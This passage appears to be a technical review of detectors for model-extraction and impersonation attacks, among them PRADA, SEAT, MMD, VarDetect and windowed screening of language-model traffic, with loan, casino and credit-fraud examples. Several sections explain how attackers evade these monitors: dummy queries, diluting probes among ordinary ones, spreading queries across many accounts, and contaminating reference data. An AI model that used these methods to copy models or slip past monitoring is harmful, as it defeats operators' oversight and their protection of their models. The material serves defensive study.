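The lender can combine the two types of history by using a wide distance threshold within each broker's account to catch disguised searches and a narrow one across all accounts to catch nearly exact copies. It has to calibrate the two thresholds together, because an honest application can now trigger either alarm.

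### The privacy cost of storing queries

A longer history also means keeping personal data for longer. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and they give this as one reason to store short codes instead of whole images. But the codes may still reveal personal data. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original record from its code, so anyone who steals the codes and the decoder can recover a close approximation of each loan application.

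Blacklight stores one-way hashes computed with a secret salt. At 32 bytes per hash, a fingerprint of 50 hashes takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need about 1.6 gigabytes, which Li and colleagues round to two. They list the size of one fingerprint as 160 bytes, which is inconsistent with that total. Replacing the salt at each reset also prevents anyone from linking fingerprints from different periods.

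Hashes protect images better than they would protect loan forms. An income rounded to the nearest hundred euros has only a few hundred plausible values. If the lender hashed each field separately, a thief who had both the hashes and the salt could hash every plausible value and look for matches, so the lender would have to store the salt apart from the hashes and restrict access to it.

Privacy also conflicts with the second check on full distances and with rebuilding the history after retraining, because both need the full records. A lender that already keeps its applications for other purposes adds little risk by using them for the screen, but an image service that would otherwise delete its customers' pictures would create a new store of sensitive data.

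A pooled history can reveal whether a particular person has applied, even if nobody steals it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a neighbour has applied for a loan this week and can guess the details on the form. With a count threshold of three, three near-copies sent in a row would normally pass, because the third has only two near-duplicates in the history. If the neighbour's application is also there, the third copy has three and triggers the alarm. The lender can prevent this by hiding alarms from applicants, for example by sending a random sample of ordinary applications to the same manual review.

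## Detecting probing whose queries are not near-duplicates

A rival insurer that wants to copy a pricing model has little reason to send near-identical requests, because a second quote for almost the same driver reveals very little more about the model. The insurer learns more by varying the age, the car and the postcode. Suppose any two of its requests match with a probability of 1 in 100,000, as unrelated loan applications did in the previous section. In a batch of 5,000, each request then has an average of 0.05 near-duplicates among the others, and a duplicate screen lets the whole batch through.

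Some attackers spread their queries out on purpose. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to pick queries from a large pool of images. One of them, k-center, selects images that are as far apart as possible.

A detector can still compare the whole batch with normal traffic. Few real 18-year-olds insure expensive sports cars. If the insurer draws ages and cars independently, its batch will contain far too many such combinations, even though each one is possible and no two requests are alike.

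How visible the attack is depends on where the queries come from. Pal and colleagues distinguish three sources:

- Random inputs, which the attacker generates from scratch.
- Altered examples, which the attacker makes by adding small changes to a few real inputs of the right kind.
- Unrelated pictures, such as holiday photographs sent to a model that recognises traffic signs.

Altered examples are the most likely to leave near-duplicates behind.

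### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that measures the distance from each query to the closest earlier one. The distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution, and PRADA assumes that the distances between an honest customer's queries do too. An attacker who makes new queries by altering earlier ones controls these distances, so they cluster around a few values.

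One tested attack starts with 100 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, the attacker adds an altered copy of every picture sent so far, so ten rounds bring the total to 102,400. If the alteration raises or lowers each of a picture's 784 pixel values by λ, the Euclidean distance between each copy and the picture it was made from is √784 · λ = 28λ.

PRADA handles each customer separately:

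1. Note the class that the model predicts for the new query, and measure the distance to the nearest stored query with the same predicted class.
2. Add this distance to the customer's list.
3. Store the query for later comparisons only if it isn't unusually close to the stored ones. The cut-off is the mean of their nearest distances minus one standard deviation.
4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, drop any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and apply the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest.
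5. Raise an alarm if the test statistic *W* is below a threshold δ.

The statistic is

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest distance, *x̄* is the mean, and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. *W* is close to 1 for a bell-shaped list and lower for other shapes.

PRADA was tested on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before PRADA raised an alarm.

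| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies, pushed towards the nearest other class | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Altered copies, pushed towards a random class | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Random colour changes | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Random pictures, then points between them | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False positive rate per block of 50 legitimate queries | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

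The 0.1 percent figure excludes one kind of legitimate traffic, a series of photographs of the same road sign taken from an approaching car. On those series, δ = 0.94 produced many false alarms. The attack that PRADA missed at δ = 0.87 used a large step, which happened to produce distances similar to those between natural pictures.

Most alarms came soon after the attacker changed tactics, for example from real digits to altered copies after 100 queries. By then, the attacker already had the model's answers for the real pictures. With the study's best training method, a copy trained on 100 real digits scored 82.9 percent for agreement with the original model, and the full attack of 102,400 queries raised this only to 97.9 percent. For traffic signs, a copy trained on the answers for the real pictures scored 32.0 percent and the best full attack reached 62.5 percent, so an early alarm prevented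 more of the copying there.

An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to restore the bell shape. PRADA's designers calculated that this would take three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. They treated the figure as a lower bound because they chose suitable distances without producing pictures to match. Simple ways of making those pictures, such as adding random noise to natural ones, did not fool the detector.

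Attacks that use unrelated pictures are a bigger problem. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA relies on attackers mixing queries from different distributions. An attacker who sends only ordinary photographs from another collection doesn't do this, so the distances between queries can look normal throughout. Pal and colleagues consider these attacks the most potent kind and also conclude that PRADA can't detect them.

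### SEAT and the number of similar pairs

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries within an account. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes SEAT's main component as a similarity encoder trained with adversarial examples.

Counting similar pairs across an account can expose an attack that counting each query's neighbours would miss. Suppose an attacker sends 100 different pictures and one altered copy of each. No query has more than one near-duplicate, so a screen with a count threshold of three raises no alert. But the account's 200 queries contain 100 similar pairs out of 19,900, which may be far more than an honest customer produces.

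Liu, Guo and Dong summarise SEAT's original results in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, their June 2026 study of language-model traffic. SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of legitimate accounts across 13 sets of image queries. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Its protection, like that of Chen and colleagues' detector, depends on how hard it is to open another account. SEAT also relies on counting similar pairs of queries, and an attacker who chooses queries with k-center sends as few such pairs as possible.

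### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches directly, whether or not either contains near-duplicates. Let *A* be a batch of new queries and *B* a batch of normal ones, and let φ be a function that turns each query's representation into a list of features. Then

MMD(*A*, *B*) = ‖ (1/|*A*|) Σ φ(*a*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ φ(*b*) ‖

where |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of queries. If φ simply returned the original numbers, MMD would compare only the averages of the two batches and miss any difference in spread. The usual remedy is a φ with infinitely many features, which nobody has to compute because the result depends only on products between pairs of queries. A Gaussian kernel supplies those products:

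*K*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*x*) · φ(*y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Squaring the definition gives

MMD² = (average *K* within *A*) + (average *K* within *B*) − 2 · (average *K* between *A* and *B*)

Suppose that each query is a single number, σ is 1, and the normal batch is {1, 3}. Three new batches have the same average as the normal one:

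| New batch | Within normal batch | Within new batch | Between batches | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0 |
| {2, 2} | 0.568 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.355 |
| {0, 4} | 0.568 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.450 |

MMD is clearly above zero for both {2, 2}, where the queries are too alike, and {0, 4}, where they are too spread out. A duplicate screen would flag only {2, 2}.

If the width σ is very large, all queries look similar and MMD is close to zero for any two batches. If it is very small, each query resembles only itself. Pal and colleagues therefore combine several widths, as do Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also leave out the comparison of each query with itself, so two batches from the same distribution score zero on average, though a single score can be slightly negative.

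### VarDetect

Pal and colleagues built VarDetect, which applies MMD to the last 100 queries from each user. It first reduces each picture to 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, this network computes a mean and a standard deviation for each number, then draws the number at random from that distribution. Its training loss penalizes differences between the distribution and a target chosen in advance.

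VarDetect trains a network to place the protected model's training pictures around 0 in all 32 dimensions, and noisy versions of the same pictures around 5. The two centres are 5√32 ≈ 28 apart, while each cloud of points has a standard deviation of only 1 in every dimension. The training needs no real attack data. Pal and colleagues expected attack queries to land nearer the noisy pictures than the clean ones, and in their tests they did.

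After the first 100 queries, each new query replaces the oldest, and VarDetect recalculates the MMD between the user's queries and the training pictures. To save time, it averages the MMD over 100 random draws of 20 queries and 20 training pictures. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels, so the MMD can be at most √10 ≈ 3.2.

Pal and colleagues tried several thresholds on three collections of pictures: clothes, traffic signs and house numbers. The honest users sent pictures either of classes the model knew or of similar but unfamiliar classes, such as traffic signs that were not in the training set. The table shows in how many of the three collections each kind of query traffic raised an alarm.

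| Threshold | Random inputs | Altered examples | Unrelated pictures | Honest, unfamiliar classes | Honest, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this table, a threshold of 0.5 separates attackers from honest users perfectly. At 0.25, honest users with slightly unusual pictures would trigger the alarm in two of the three collections. Each entry records only whether a whole data set triggered the alarm, so the table gives no false positive rate per user.

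Blocking users at VarDetect's first alarm ruined most copies. Without VarDetect, attackers who sent 100,000 unrelated pictures built copies that were 81 to 94 percent accurate. With it, accuracy fell to between 7 and 16 percent. Attackers who used altered examples lost less accuracy: their copies fell from 85 to 76 percent for the clothes classifier, from 71 to 41 percent for house numbers, and from 90 to 54 percent for traffic signs. These attackers start with real pictures of the right kind and, as with PRADA, had probably learned a good deal before the block.

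An attacker can also hide malicious queries among innocent ones. On the clothes classifier, VarDetect with a threshold of 0.25 detected attackers when 15 percent of their queries were malicious, but not when only 5 percent were. Across all three collections, it detected every diluted attack at 15 percent except one with unrelated pictures of traffic signs, which it detected at 25 percent. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore has to send at least four to seven times as many queries in total. Pal and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of the encoder and let them adjust pictures so that their encodings resembled those of normal pictures. None succeeded, but this test used only the digit collection and one method of adjustment.

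### Windows of language-model traffic

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to text and stopped assuming that the operator knows which queries belong together. Their detector examines a window of traffic from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It turns each query into a list of numbers with a ready-made sentence encoder, then averages the MMD between the window and each of 20 batches of past normal queries. The threshold is the 95th percentile of 1,000 scores that each compare one normal batch with another, so the operator needs no examples of attacks to set it.

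Liu and colleagues tested fourteen pairs of attack and normal text. Some attackers asked medical questions or put reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, while others built queries from Wikipedia articles. The normal queries included medical chats, film reviews and news. Each window held 1,500 queries, and the attacker's share ranged from 5 to 100 percent. For comparison, they adapted six other detectors to the same encoder and windows, including PRADA, SEAT and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic relative to that traffic's spread.

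| Detector | Normal windows flagged | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

All the rates are per window. Mahalanobis distance detects more of the 5 percent attacks, but it also flags one normal window in seven.

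The average of 59.0 percent covers fourteen pairs with widely different results. At a 5 percent share, MMD caught every window of template-wrapped questions, but only 4 percent of windows that mixed queries built from Wikipedia with normal questions from either of two question-answering collections. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to attack queries that are close in meaning to the normal ones.

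Window size matters even more. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, its average feature list moves a fraction ρ of the way from normal towards a pure attack. The expected MMD² is therefore ρ² times that of a pure attack. Random variation in the score shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries, so the signal stands out from the noise in proportion to ρ²*n*. Results from five of the fourteen pairs follow this order:

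| Window | Attack share | ρ²*n* | Detection rate per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 queries | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 queries | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

By this reasoning, if an attacker halves the share of probing queries, the operator needs windows four times as long. If the operator pools all traffic, other customers' queries lower that share without any effort from the attacker.

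Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could choose less conspicuous queries. In one setting, two such strategies cut the detection rate at a 5 percent share from 84 percent to 70 and 78 percent. At shares of 10 percent or more, MMD still detected every attack. The strategies also made the copied models less accurate, lowering accuracy from 76 to about 67 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might find a better compromise between avoiding detection and making an accurate copy.

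### Why so few normal windows raised an alarm

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5 percent of normal windows, but the detector flagged 0.3 percent, probably because the calibration and test scores are not comparable. Each calibration score comes from a single pair of batches, whereas each test score is an average over 20 reference batches. Averaging reduces random variation, so normal windows rarely exceed a threshold set from single-pair scores.

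The size of the effect follows from the formula for MMD². If all batches are independent and equally large, a quarter of the variance comes from the comparisons within the tested window, a quarter from those within the reference batch, and half from those between the two. Averaging over *L* reference batches leaves the first quarter alone and divides the rest by *L*:

variance of test scores / variance of calibration scores = 1/4 + 3/(4*L*)

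For *L* = 20 this is 0.2875, so the test scores have a standard deviation 54 percent as large as that of the calibration scores. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile of the calibration scores is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. That distance is 3.07 standard deviations of the test scores, so about 0.1 percent of normal windows would exceed it. The measured rates fit this account reasonably well. The detector flagged 5.3 percent of normal windows with a single reference batch and 0.3 percent with 20.

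An operator who wants a particular false positive rate should therefore average the calibration scores the same way as the test scores. The stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate. On the five pairs, moving the threshold to the 90th percentile raised the detection rate at a 5 percent share from 74.4 to 83.6 percent, and raised the percentage of normal windows flagged from zero to 1.6.

### Too alike or too unlike

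When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA and SEAT to text using the detectors' original rules, neither reliably distinguished attackers from normal users. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6 percent of normal users' query streams and 49.0 percent of attackers'. SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of normal accounts and 15.0 percent of attackers' accounts.

The detectors miss some attacks partly because they check for deviation in only one direction. SEAT raises an alarm when queries are too similar. Questions wrapped in a template may be that similar, but queries built from encyclopedia articles on every subject could easily be more varied than a normal stream of film reviews. When Liu and colleagues let the adapted version of SEAT also raise an alarm for unusually few similar pairs, its average per-window detection rate across the five attack shares rose from 33.9 to 78.2 percent, while the share of normal windows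 flagged rose from 7.0 to 13.0 percent. The same change raised adapted PRADA's detection rate by 30.4 percentage points.

A two-sided rule can still fail when opposite deviations cancel out. In one pair, the attacker drew queries from Wikipedia and the normal users sent film reviews. Adapted PRADA detected 69 percent of windows when the attacker sent 25 percent of the queries, none at 50 percent and all at 100 percent. Its score most likely left the normal range on one side, then passed back through it as the attacker's share grew and left on the other side. MMD avoids this problem because its expected score rises steadily with the attacker's share.

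An operator who already runs a duplicate screen could, with little extra work, also use it to flag users who submit unusually few near-duplicates. If most loan brokers have some clients who resemble one another, a broker whose 2,000 applications contain no near-duplicates is unusual. But none of the studies above tested this section's four detectors on loan or insurance records, so the operator would have to measure how often honest brokers submit no near-duplicates.

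### Attack queries in the reference data

MMD depends on a clean sample of normal traffic. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the reference data, recalculated the threshold and tested the detector again on all fourteen pairs. The table gives the share of windows flagged.

| Attack share in reference data | Clean windows | 5% attack | 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
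| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

Attack queries in the reference data contaminate the baseline that the detector compares each window against. If they make up a share *c* of the reference data and a share ρ of the window, the expected MMD² is (ρ − *c*)² times its value for a pure attack against clean data, so only the gap between the two shares matters. A gap of five percentage points gives a flag rate of 57 to 63 percent in every row where it occurs, whether the extra attack queries are in the window or in the reference data. A gap of ten points gives 90 to 94 percent, and with no gap the detector flags almost nothing.

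When attack queries make up 5 percent of the reference data, the screen flags most clean windows and passes nearly all windows with that same share of attack queries. It still flagged all pure attack windows in every test.

Attack queries could slowly contaminate the reference data if the operator keeps adding recent traffic to it. Pal and colleagues suggest retraining VarDetect on a user's queries when the security team decides that an alarm was false, so a wrong decision would train the detector to accept that attacker's queries. Liu and colleagues recommend a trusted core of reference queries, controlled updates and regular checks on recent normal traffic. A sudden rise in alarms after an update would be one warning sign.

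### Copying spread over many accounts

Large-scale copying may involve far more accounts than these experiments did. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting the capabilities of its language model, Claude, to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. The technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic notes that it is legitimate in itself and that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

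The average is about 670 exchanges per account, so an average account would never fill a window of 1,500 queries. Shorter windows might be enough if the accounts did nothing but copy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, even windows of 100 queries kept the detection rate near 100 percent at attack shares of 50 and 100 percent. Accounts that mixed in ordinary work would be much harder to detect individually.

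Pooling all traffic would fill the windows but reduce the attack's share of each one. If the 16 million exchanges were part of a billion over the same period, they would make up 1.6 percent of traffic. By the ρ²*n* rule, the operator would then need windows of about 14,600 queries to detect them as reliably as a 5 percent share in windows of 1,500.

The operator can also look for accounts that resemble one another. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far the features of an account's queries deviate from those of the model's training data, using only 50 queries. It then treats accounts with similar deviations as possible colluders. This can work even when no two queries are alike, because an attacker who splits a varied set of queries at random among many accounts gives each account a sample from the same unusual distribution.

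## Detecting impersonation by repeated profiles

Unlike someone who probes a model, an impostor already knows which record will get the desired answer and may need only one query. Hall's example in the O'Reilly article is a casino that gives free rooms to big spenders. Someone finds out which characteristics lead the casino's model to offer a free room and gets one by claiming to have them. They may have learned this from an employee or a copy of the model, so the casino's query history may contain no probing queries. Hall adds that they could share the strategy with others, which could cause large losses.

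Banks face a similar problem. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) describe fraudsters who applied online for accounts at a large consumer bank under stolen or invented identities, then quickly spent the credit line that came with the account. About 2 percent of applications from people over 50 were fraudulent, compared with 1 percent for younger applicants. The researchers suggest that fraudsters may prefer to pose as older people because banks give older customers more credit.

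An impostor also has little reason to stay near the cut-off. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) models people who imitate the features of those with favourable outcomes. It treats the cost of cheating as more or less fixed, as when a student pays someone else to sit an exam. If claiming to gamble 100,000 euros a year is no harder than claiming 20,000, the impostor can choose a profile far above the cut-off at the first attempt instead of searching in small steps.

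### Comparing characteristics instead of names

A casino's model might predict spending from a guest's average stake, favourite game, number of visits and home region. A name would add little to the prediction, so impostors can use their own names, and must if reception checks passports. Copies of one winning profile can therefore arrive under different names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Including identifiers such as names and email addresses in the distance hides the copies. Suppose a request has ten fields and the model uses six of them. Two copies agree on those six but differ in name, email address, phone number and payment card. Gower's distance between them is 0.4 over all ten fields and 0 over the six, so a screen with a distance threshold of 0.04 finds the match only if it ignores the identifiers.

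Matching records without names can work well. *Precision Without Labels*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, uses data without personal identifiers to find people who submitted several mortgage applications. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *What About the Close Calls*, the method first separates applications by characteristics such as postcode and gender, then groups those with very similar values for others, such as credit score, income or application date. The researchers estimate that 92.3 percent of the groups it identified came from one applicant, so about one group in thirteen wrongly combined applications from different people.

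Identity theft can leave the opposite pattern. A thief who applies for a credit card with a stranger's name and birth date may give a different income and a phone number that the thief controls. An operator therefore needs to count repeats of the modelled characteristics separately from repeats of the identifiers.

Different identifiers also need different count thresholds. US identity theft regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, list a social security number as a warning sign if another customer has already submitted it, but an address or phone number only if "an unusually large number" of other people have given it. This makes sense because family members share addresses but should each have their own social security number.

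### Four cases at one casino

Suppose a casino group receives 20,000 requests for free rooms a day, and two unrelated requests have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. The lender in the section on thresholds has the same figures, so the same settings apply: three near-duplicates in one day, seven in a week or sixteen in 30 days.

| Case | History | Time window | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| One impostor sends an invented profile once | None would help | None would help | None, so the casino has to verify the claims |
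| One person uses a profile under six names in ten days | Pooled across accounts | Seven days | Modelled characteristics together with the device, phone or card |
| Forty people use a profile from forty accounts over six weeks | Pooled across accounts | 30 days | Modelled characteristics alone |
| One impostor copies a real guest's record | Records of existing guests | As long as the casino keeps those records | Modelled characteristics match, but the identity differs |

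If an impostor sends only one request, the count of matching requests is zero unless an unrelated request happens to match. *On the Approximate Communal Fraud Scoring of Credit Applications*, an early paper by Phua and colleagues, acknowledges that linking applications would probably miss this kind of fraud. Their simulated data contained 4,700 fraudulent applications, of which 500 were one-off frauds and the rest came in 420 groups of copies. The one-off frauds and the first application in each group had no earlier copy to match. Together they made up 920 of the 4,700, or about 20 percent.

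The casino can still check whether the claims are true. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) describes a method for loan applications that learns from labelled examples to detect false information about occupation, abilities, marriage and contacts. The method checks each application separately, so it doesn't need a repeated profile.

One person who sends six requests in ten days under several names stays below the weekly threshold of seven. Hall's example rule sends a request to a human reviewer whenever its count is above zero. Even with a one-day window, that rule would send about 3,600 honest requests a day for review.

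The screen can use a lower count threshold if it also requires near-duplicates to come from the same device. If two unrelated requests come from the same device with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of their profiles, then they match on both device and profile with a probability of 1 in 100 million. A weekly screen could then raise an alarm at two near-duplicates and produce about one false alarm every 50 days. If an impostor sent a request every two days, the third request would trigger the alarm. The real false alarm rate would be higher because people who share a device may also have similar profiles, such as a couple who share a tablet and both like roulette. The combined rule would miss an impostor who changed devices as well as names.

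If forty people each submit the same profile once from their own account, each account's history is empty when the request arrives. In a history pooled across accounts, the copies are about 1.05 days apart if they arrive evenly. A one-day window then holds no earlier copy, and a seven-day window holds six, one short of its threshold. A 30-day window reaches its threshold of sixteen earlier copies at the seventeenth copy, on about day 17. Unrelated requests that happen to match could trigger the seven-day or 30-day screen sooner.

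The forty people could also follow a rule instead of copying one record. Hall recommends that operators train a simple decision tree to imitate their own model, because the tree's rules can show how to impersonate a favoured customer. If the rule requires an average stake above 500 euros and more than six visits a year, all forty can satisfy it with quite different requests.

Hall's activation analysis may help against larger groups. The operator counts the requests that reach each leaf of a decision tree, where a leaf is the set of records that satisfy the same chain of rules. Hall's example of a suspicious pattern is a leaf that held 0.1 percent of the training data but receives 75 percent of the requests in an hour. At the casino, such a leaf would normally receive about 20 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so one extra request a day for six weeks would be hard to notice.

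If an impersonator copies a real guest, the guest's original request may have left the query history years ago, so the casino has to compare new requests with its customer records. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), a theoretical study of people who copy successful peers, describes the pattern to look for. It counts an altered record as peer imitation only if the record lies within a distance δ of someone who has already received a favourable decision. Hall's separate check against development data would find the copy only if the guest's record had been used to build or test the model.

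With a million guests on file, comparing each request with every guest would produce too many matches, because an honest request would match ten guests on average. The casino could lower that average to 0.1 by comparing requests only with the 10,000 guests who receive the best offers, since these are the ones worth copying. In a five-number representation, cutting the distance threshold to a quarter would lower it further to about 0.0001, or two false alarms a day, but the impostor could then avoid detection by changing a few details.

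Returning guests would match their own records, so the casino should exclude matches it has verified as the same person. Even an unexplained match is weak evidence of impersonation, because models give new customers higher scores partly for resembling good existing ones.

### Honest look-alikes

Phua and colleagues give the example of two credit card applications with the same address, home phone number and birth date, one from John Smith and one from Joan Smith. The applications could come from a fraudster submitting near-copies, from twins, or from one person whose first name was mistyped on one of them.

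Members of a household tend to share identifiers such as an address and phone number, while their incomes and jobs often differ. They will therefore cause more false alarms in a count of matching identifiers. Geographic distance can help distinguish them from fraudsters. In the early simulated study, Phua and colleagues gave a link more weight if the two applications came from distant postcodes, assuming that fraudsters are more likely than families to use the same details in places far apart.

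Colleagues on one pay scale have the same employer and income but different addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. They look the same as forty strangers who share a profile that gets approved, so the lender can't tell the two groups apart by counting repeated profiles. It has to check with the employer or ask for payslips.

Forms that one broker fills in may share a device, a network address and a set of default answers. A lender can assess the broker's whole record instead of judging each match separately. The 2023 survey *Behavioral Authentication for Security and Safety* describes a system for finding fraudulent agents on large online loan platforms. The system uses 26 features from sources such as communication logs and the application histories of agents and borrowers.

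Corrected resubmissions are easier to recognise, because the identity is the same and the two forms usually arrive close together. Phua and colleagues ignored a repeat if all its fields matched an earlier application from the same organisation within 120 minutes. Their standard version tolerated small spelling differences, so it would also have ignored a repeat that corrected one letter in a long surname, but it would have counted one with a completely new address. A lender could instead count all applications from one verified person as a single entry in the search for shared profiles, and leave that person's repeated attempts to the screen for probing.

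People who really belong to a favoured group may attract more suspicion because impostors copy them. Jesus and colleagues trained ordinary fraud classifiers on synthetic data modelled on a bank's applications. The most accurate classifiers flagged legitimate applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones. A screen that compares every request with the most favoured customers could have the same effect, although these classifiers were not duplicate screens.

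### Tests on credit applications

*Resilient Identity Crime Detection*, by Phua and colleagues, comes closest to a real test of these ideas. A credit bureau supplied several million applications that 31 organisations had received over 13 months, more than 10,000 a day. The researchers compared 19 identity fields, including names, addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. They expected fraudsters to repeat themselves because someone who invents identities will reuse one that has worked, and someone who steals an identity has to use it quickly in several places before the victim notices.

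Their communal detection layer links a new application to an earlier one if at least three fields match. The combination of matching fields, such as "same surname, address and phone number", is the link type. Every month, the system ranks the types by how often they occur and puts the most common 100 on a whitelist, on the assumption that these mostly reflect family ties and other genuine relationships. The most common type gets a weight of 0.01, the next 0.02, and so on up to 1. A link's score is the total weight of its matching fields multiplied by the weight of its type. If the type is not on the whitelist, the score is not reduced.

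The score of a new application *v* adds up its links to earlier applications *u*:

*S*(*v*) = Σ [0.2 · link score + 0.8 · *S*(*u*) / number of *u*'s own earlier links]

The last term is zero if *u* had no earlier links. Suppose six applications arrive one after another and every pair matches on three of six equally weighted fields, so each link scores 0.5. If the link type is 25th on the whitelist, its weight of 0.25 reduces the link score to 0.125.

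| Application | Score without discount | Score with whitelist discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.181 |
| 6 | 0.968 | 0.242 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the third application triggers an alarm if the type isn't on the whitelist, and the sixth does if it is. The scores rise faster than a simple count of applications because each new score includes some of the suspicion from earlier applications.

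The whitelist is vulnerable to large groups. Forty matching applications contain 780 pairs, so they can add as many links to the monthly ranking as 780 married couples. A big enough group could get its own link type discounted the following month. The system automatically changes its settings to make the whitelist harder to predict, but a large group can still influence the ranking.

A second layer, spike detection, counts how often single values such as a phone number recur. It also recalculates the weight of each field, and communal detection can use these weights. The researchers measured performance with the F-measure:

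*F* = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Both rates are per application.

| Version | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Communal detection without whitelist | Below 0.09 |
| Communal detection with whitelist | Above 0.10 |
| The same, with self-adjusting settings | Above 0.16 |
| Communal detection with field weights from spike detection and the best settings | Above 0.23 |
| Best of five standard classifiers | Above 0.08 |

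The first three results are for an alarm threshold of 0.2 and the last two for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. Removing the whitelist also increased false positives by about 10 percent, which is good evidence that allowing for genuine relationships helps. The comparison with standard classifiers is less convincing, because the researchers ran them with default settings. Phua, Gayler and colleagues had also reported fewer false alarms with an earlier version of the method, tested on several hundred thousand real applications, in *On the communal analysis suspicion scoring for identity crime* (2009).

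The highest F-measure in the tests was 0.25, which is low. If precision and the detection rate were equal, both would be 25 percent, and there would be three false alarms for every true one. The researchers had removed 90 percent of the applications not known to be fraudulent. With all of them included, the same false positive rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every true one, and precision would fall to about 3 percent. Actual precision could be higher, because some of the alarms counted as false may have been for frauds that nobody had labelled.

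The results also leave out applications with a score of zero, so a fraudster who sent a single application without any links doesn't count as a miss. Performance varied widely between organisations. Among the five largest, the F-measure ranged from just above 0.05 to above 0.22.

Phua and colleagues concluded that successful fraud appears as sudden, sharp spikes in duplicates. Their formula for spikes doesn't test this well, because it adds 0.2 times a value's share of today's applications to 0.8 times its average share on earlier days. A phone number that appears on 1 percent of applications every day scores 1 percent, while one that jumps from zero to 3 percent scores only 0.6 percent. The results show that links between applications helped identify known frauds, but they are weaker evidence of how suddenly those links appeared.

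### From credit fraud to attacks on a model

The reasons for reusing a successful identity also apply to a successful profile, so this research supports Hall's expectation that impostors will repeat themselves. It provides less evidence about whether an operator can recognise the repeats. Phua and colleagues compared identifiers, while casino guests with the same profile may share only their modelled characteristics. The best settings also required exact matches, so the tests provide little evidence about near-duplicates. And because the applications were historical, fraudsters could not adapt to the system.

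More recent research also focuses on shared identifiers. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) groups payment accounts using links such as phone numbers, bank accounts and national identity numbers. It reports that the system found previously undetected fraud rings in live use.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a store that records how many payments from each device turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate. Several institutions can share it without exchanging customer data, because it contains only counts and hashes of device details. In a simulation, sharing the store was as beneficial as having one institution hold everyone's history, and the benefit grew with the number of institutions. But the store depends on confirmed frauds, and a casino may never discover that a guest who received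 a free room had lied about their spending.

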